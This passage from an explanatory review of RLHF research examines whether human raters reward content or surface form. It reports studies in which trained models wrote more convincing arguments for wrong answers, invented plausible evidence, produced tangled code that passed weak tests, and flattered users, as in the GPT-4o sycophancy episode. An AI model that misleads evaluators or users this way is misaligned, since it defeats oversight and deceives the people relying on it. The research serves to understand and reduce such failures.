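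Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. But that doesn't explain why labelers liked the human summaries so little. The researchers suspect that some labelers used copied wording as a quick test of accuracy, since matching a sentence to the source is much faster than checking a paraphrase.

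If so, these labelers did care about content but judged it by a surface feature. Their shortcut rewarded the model for true statements but not for condensing the text in its own words. Training on a rater's shortcut therefore produces whatever text passes the rater's test most easily, which isn't necessarily false text.

The labelers also shared a standard that the researchers didn't. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same one of the four 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 46% for labelers and researchers, apparently by mistake.)

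Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting more labels would solve all these difficulties. They suggested asking people to describe or correct a summary's problems, because people who disagree about which of two problems is worse may still agree that both are real. Dou and colleagues later built their error-marking method around a similar task.

### Closer supervision of labelers

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to prevent the mismatch by working closely with their labelers. They paid by the hour instead of by the comparison and trained each labeler on examples the researchers had already judged, some with explanations. They kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They then ran a shared chat room, held office hours, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

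The task also discouraged skimming. Before seeing the Reddit post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time.

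The larger of the two trained models had 6.7 billion parameters. After an adjustment for length, labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. They also rated its summaries higher on all four qualities they scored, including accuracy, than those of a model trained only to imitate people. The biggest gain was in coverage of the post.

The reward model also learned something about content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Swapping roles barely changes the form of a text, so raters who looked only at form could not have taught the reward model to detect the error.

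A bias toward longer summaries remained, and it was stronger in the reward model than in the human evaluators. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Some of the bias in a trained model may therefore come from the reward model's errors, even if its raters are careful.

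Those errors matter more as training continues. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an earlier reward model, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

Closer supervision can't explain all of the improvement over the 2019 study, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started from one that had already learned to imitate human summaries. In the 2019 study, models that started this way copied far less, 6% of the time for posts and 30% for news. Still, the results show that trained, well-supervised labelers can teach a model about content. This took thousands of hours of labelers' work and a great deal of the researchers' own time.

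### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could measure both what a model got right and what people believed it got right.

In the first task, a model read a story or article averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the passage. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their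 own test cases.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. A pilot had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

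Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgments considerably:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

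The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Less effort by evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

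The trained reading model wrote more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Evaluators had often caught the original model's arguments switching from one answer to the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. In one case, the original model's program was organized clearly enough for an evaluator to see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.1% for the original model's program.

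Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded answers for actually being correct, which for programming meant passing every test in the dataset. The models became more accurate, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than before. In the reading task, the model earned nothing for a good explanation, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

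The researchers had screened the evaluators, given them practice and dropped those who simply agreed with the model. People who rate text casually for a website might be easier to mislead, but the study didn't test this. It also covered just two tasks and models with about 7 billion parameters.

### A dispute about the experiment

Other researchers found a more serious limitation when they examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

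The model being trained wasn't given enough of the story either. The code cut each passage so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to argue well without learning which answer is right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

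They then repeated the version with Arena votes, using the full stories and a newer model (Llama 3.1) that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original study, it had stayed at around 50%, the same as guessing.

When they kept the newer model but again left out the text that had originally been missing, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They had taken that fall as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward. Its absence undercuts their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original problem, since the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference.

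Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown that people would judge the corrected model's answers more accurately. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited the length of programs. The researchers think these limits may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

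The original researchers said that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the paper hadn't mentioned that the limit was deliberate. In terms of the invented example, the experiment set the weight on content almost to zero. It shows what training can do when the people supplying the reward don't check the source, which is true of some crowd workers. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a reward that carries even some information about content can lead to a large gain in accuracy.

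### Confidence and flattery

Training on ratings may reinforce a confident tone. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers missed more errors in assertive responses, which also tended to get higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers then compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large number of human preferences, with other models from 2023. At the same quality rating, Llama 2's responses were more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways that could affect their tone.

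Training can also teach a model to agree with its users. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they blame feedback from users rather than from paid raters. Unlike paid raters, who have instructions to follow, users may reward a pleasant answer because they enjoy it.

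*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when bias in preference data skews the reward and then changes a model's behavior. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that the problem is broader than flattery. A model that can earn rewards without being accurate has an incentive to disregard the truth, which can also lead to empty rhetoric, vague claims and statements that are true but misleading.

### Rewards for separate errors

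When a single preference hides why a rater chose an answer, one remedy is to train on errors that raters mark. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers read short answers to factual questions alongside source passages. The workers marked three kinds of problem: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support; and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind.

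One example in the paper is a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. A preference reward gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35. With separate rewards, the model learns which sentence was wrong, because the first gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for a factual error, while the second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factual accuracy. The whole answer also gets +0.3 for completeness.

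The same workers also compared pairs of answers, so that the researchers could train another model in the usual way. Either task took about six minutes per question. The researchers started with T5-large, an older Google model that had learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Their automatic scores show what each kind of feedback changed:

| Training | Sentences without factual errors | Passages without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Completeness score |
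|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| Plus preferences | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| Plus separate rewards | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

These scores come from the same reward models that trained the last system, which gives it an advantage. But human evaluators who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions found a similar pattern. On this task, training on ordinary preferences greatly reduced factual errors, and training on separate rewards reduced them further. Unlike many crowd raters, the workers who gave the preferences had the source passages and instructions to base their choices on all the errors they could find.

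The advantage over preference training was smaller when evaluators judged whole answers. They preferred the model with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. With 200 questions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The same workers had also supplied the training data, so the evaluation could not reveal errors they habitually missed.

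Workers' overall preferences were hard to predict. The preference reward model matched their choices 57.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model that compared answers for completeness, the most similar task, reached 70.9%. The factual reward model was right about 77.8% of sentences, but this figure isn't directly comparable because that model judged one sentence at a time and most sentences had no error.

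A model can also exploit separate rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the model copied large parts of the passages, and its answers grew from about 102 to 179 words on average. When they removed the reward for factual accuracy, it answered without using the passages and made up many facts. Even with all three rewards, the developer has to choose openly how much each should count, a trade-off that an overall preference leaves to each rater. For example, lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers longer and raised the share of sentences without factual errors from 76.0% to 86.0%.

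### Unstable judgments of harm

Another possible remedy is to remove unreliable raters before training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined how much this could change the data. Their main example concerns harm and values rather than facts. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another request that meant much the same thing.

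The researchers compared each person's ratings of similar requests to measure how consistent they were. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, changing whether they were judged harmful. The inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, so their inconsistency didn't cancel out. A developer who kept everyone would train a more permissive model than a developer who removed the inconsistent raters.

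This doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model didn't become more accurate when they left out labelers who agreed less often with others.

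Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, since people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. In a second dataset, one person gave the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion about such a reply but have to give a number anyway. A factual claim is true or false whatever the rater thinks, so evidence can correct a rater's mistake about a date, but it may not settle how harmful a request is.

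### Alternatives to crowd preferences

Crowd preferences are now only one source of feedback for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the training companies do after the initial stage now has many more goals than the one that first motivated RLHF, though it describes the current focus as human preferences for style and performance. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether human preferences will matter less as developers rely more on automatically checkable rewards and data written by models, but argue that preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Neither work measures how much developers use crowd workers, experts, scoring guides, other models or automatic checks, so it is unclear how much of the feedback now comes from crowd ratings.

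None of these alternatives is sure to remove the bias. Experienced evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted most of the trained reading model's wrong answers, even when offered a bonus for accuracy. A written scoring guide can require separate scores for accuracy and style, but evaluators still have to find the errors, and someone has to decide how much each score counts.

Feedback from another model may reflect the same preference for surface form, particularly if that model learned from human choices. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalized bad grammar more than major factual errors. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their warning about unstable human judgments to systems that replace human evaluators with models.

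Automatic checks don't reward polished prose, but they can be as superficial as a hurried rater's judgment, as Wen and colleagues' two easy tests were. A good set of tests can check a program completely, but no such check is possible for most advice, summaries or stories.
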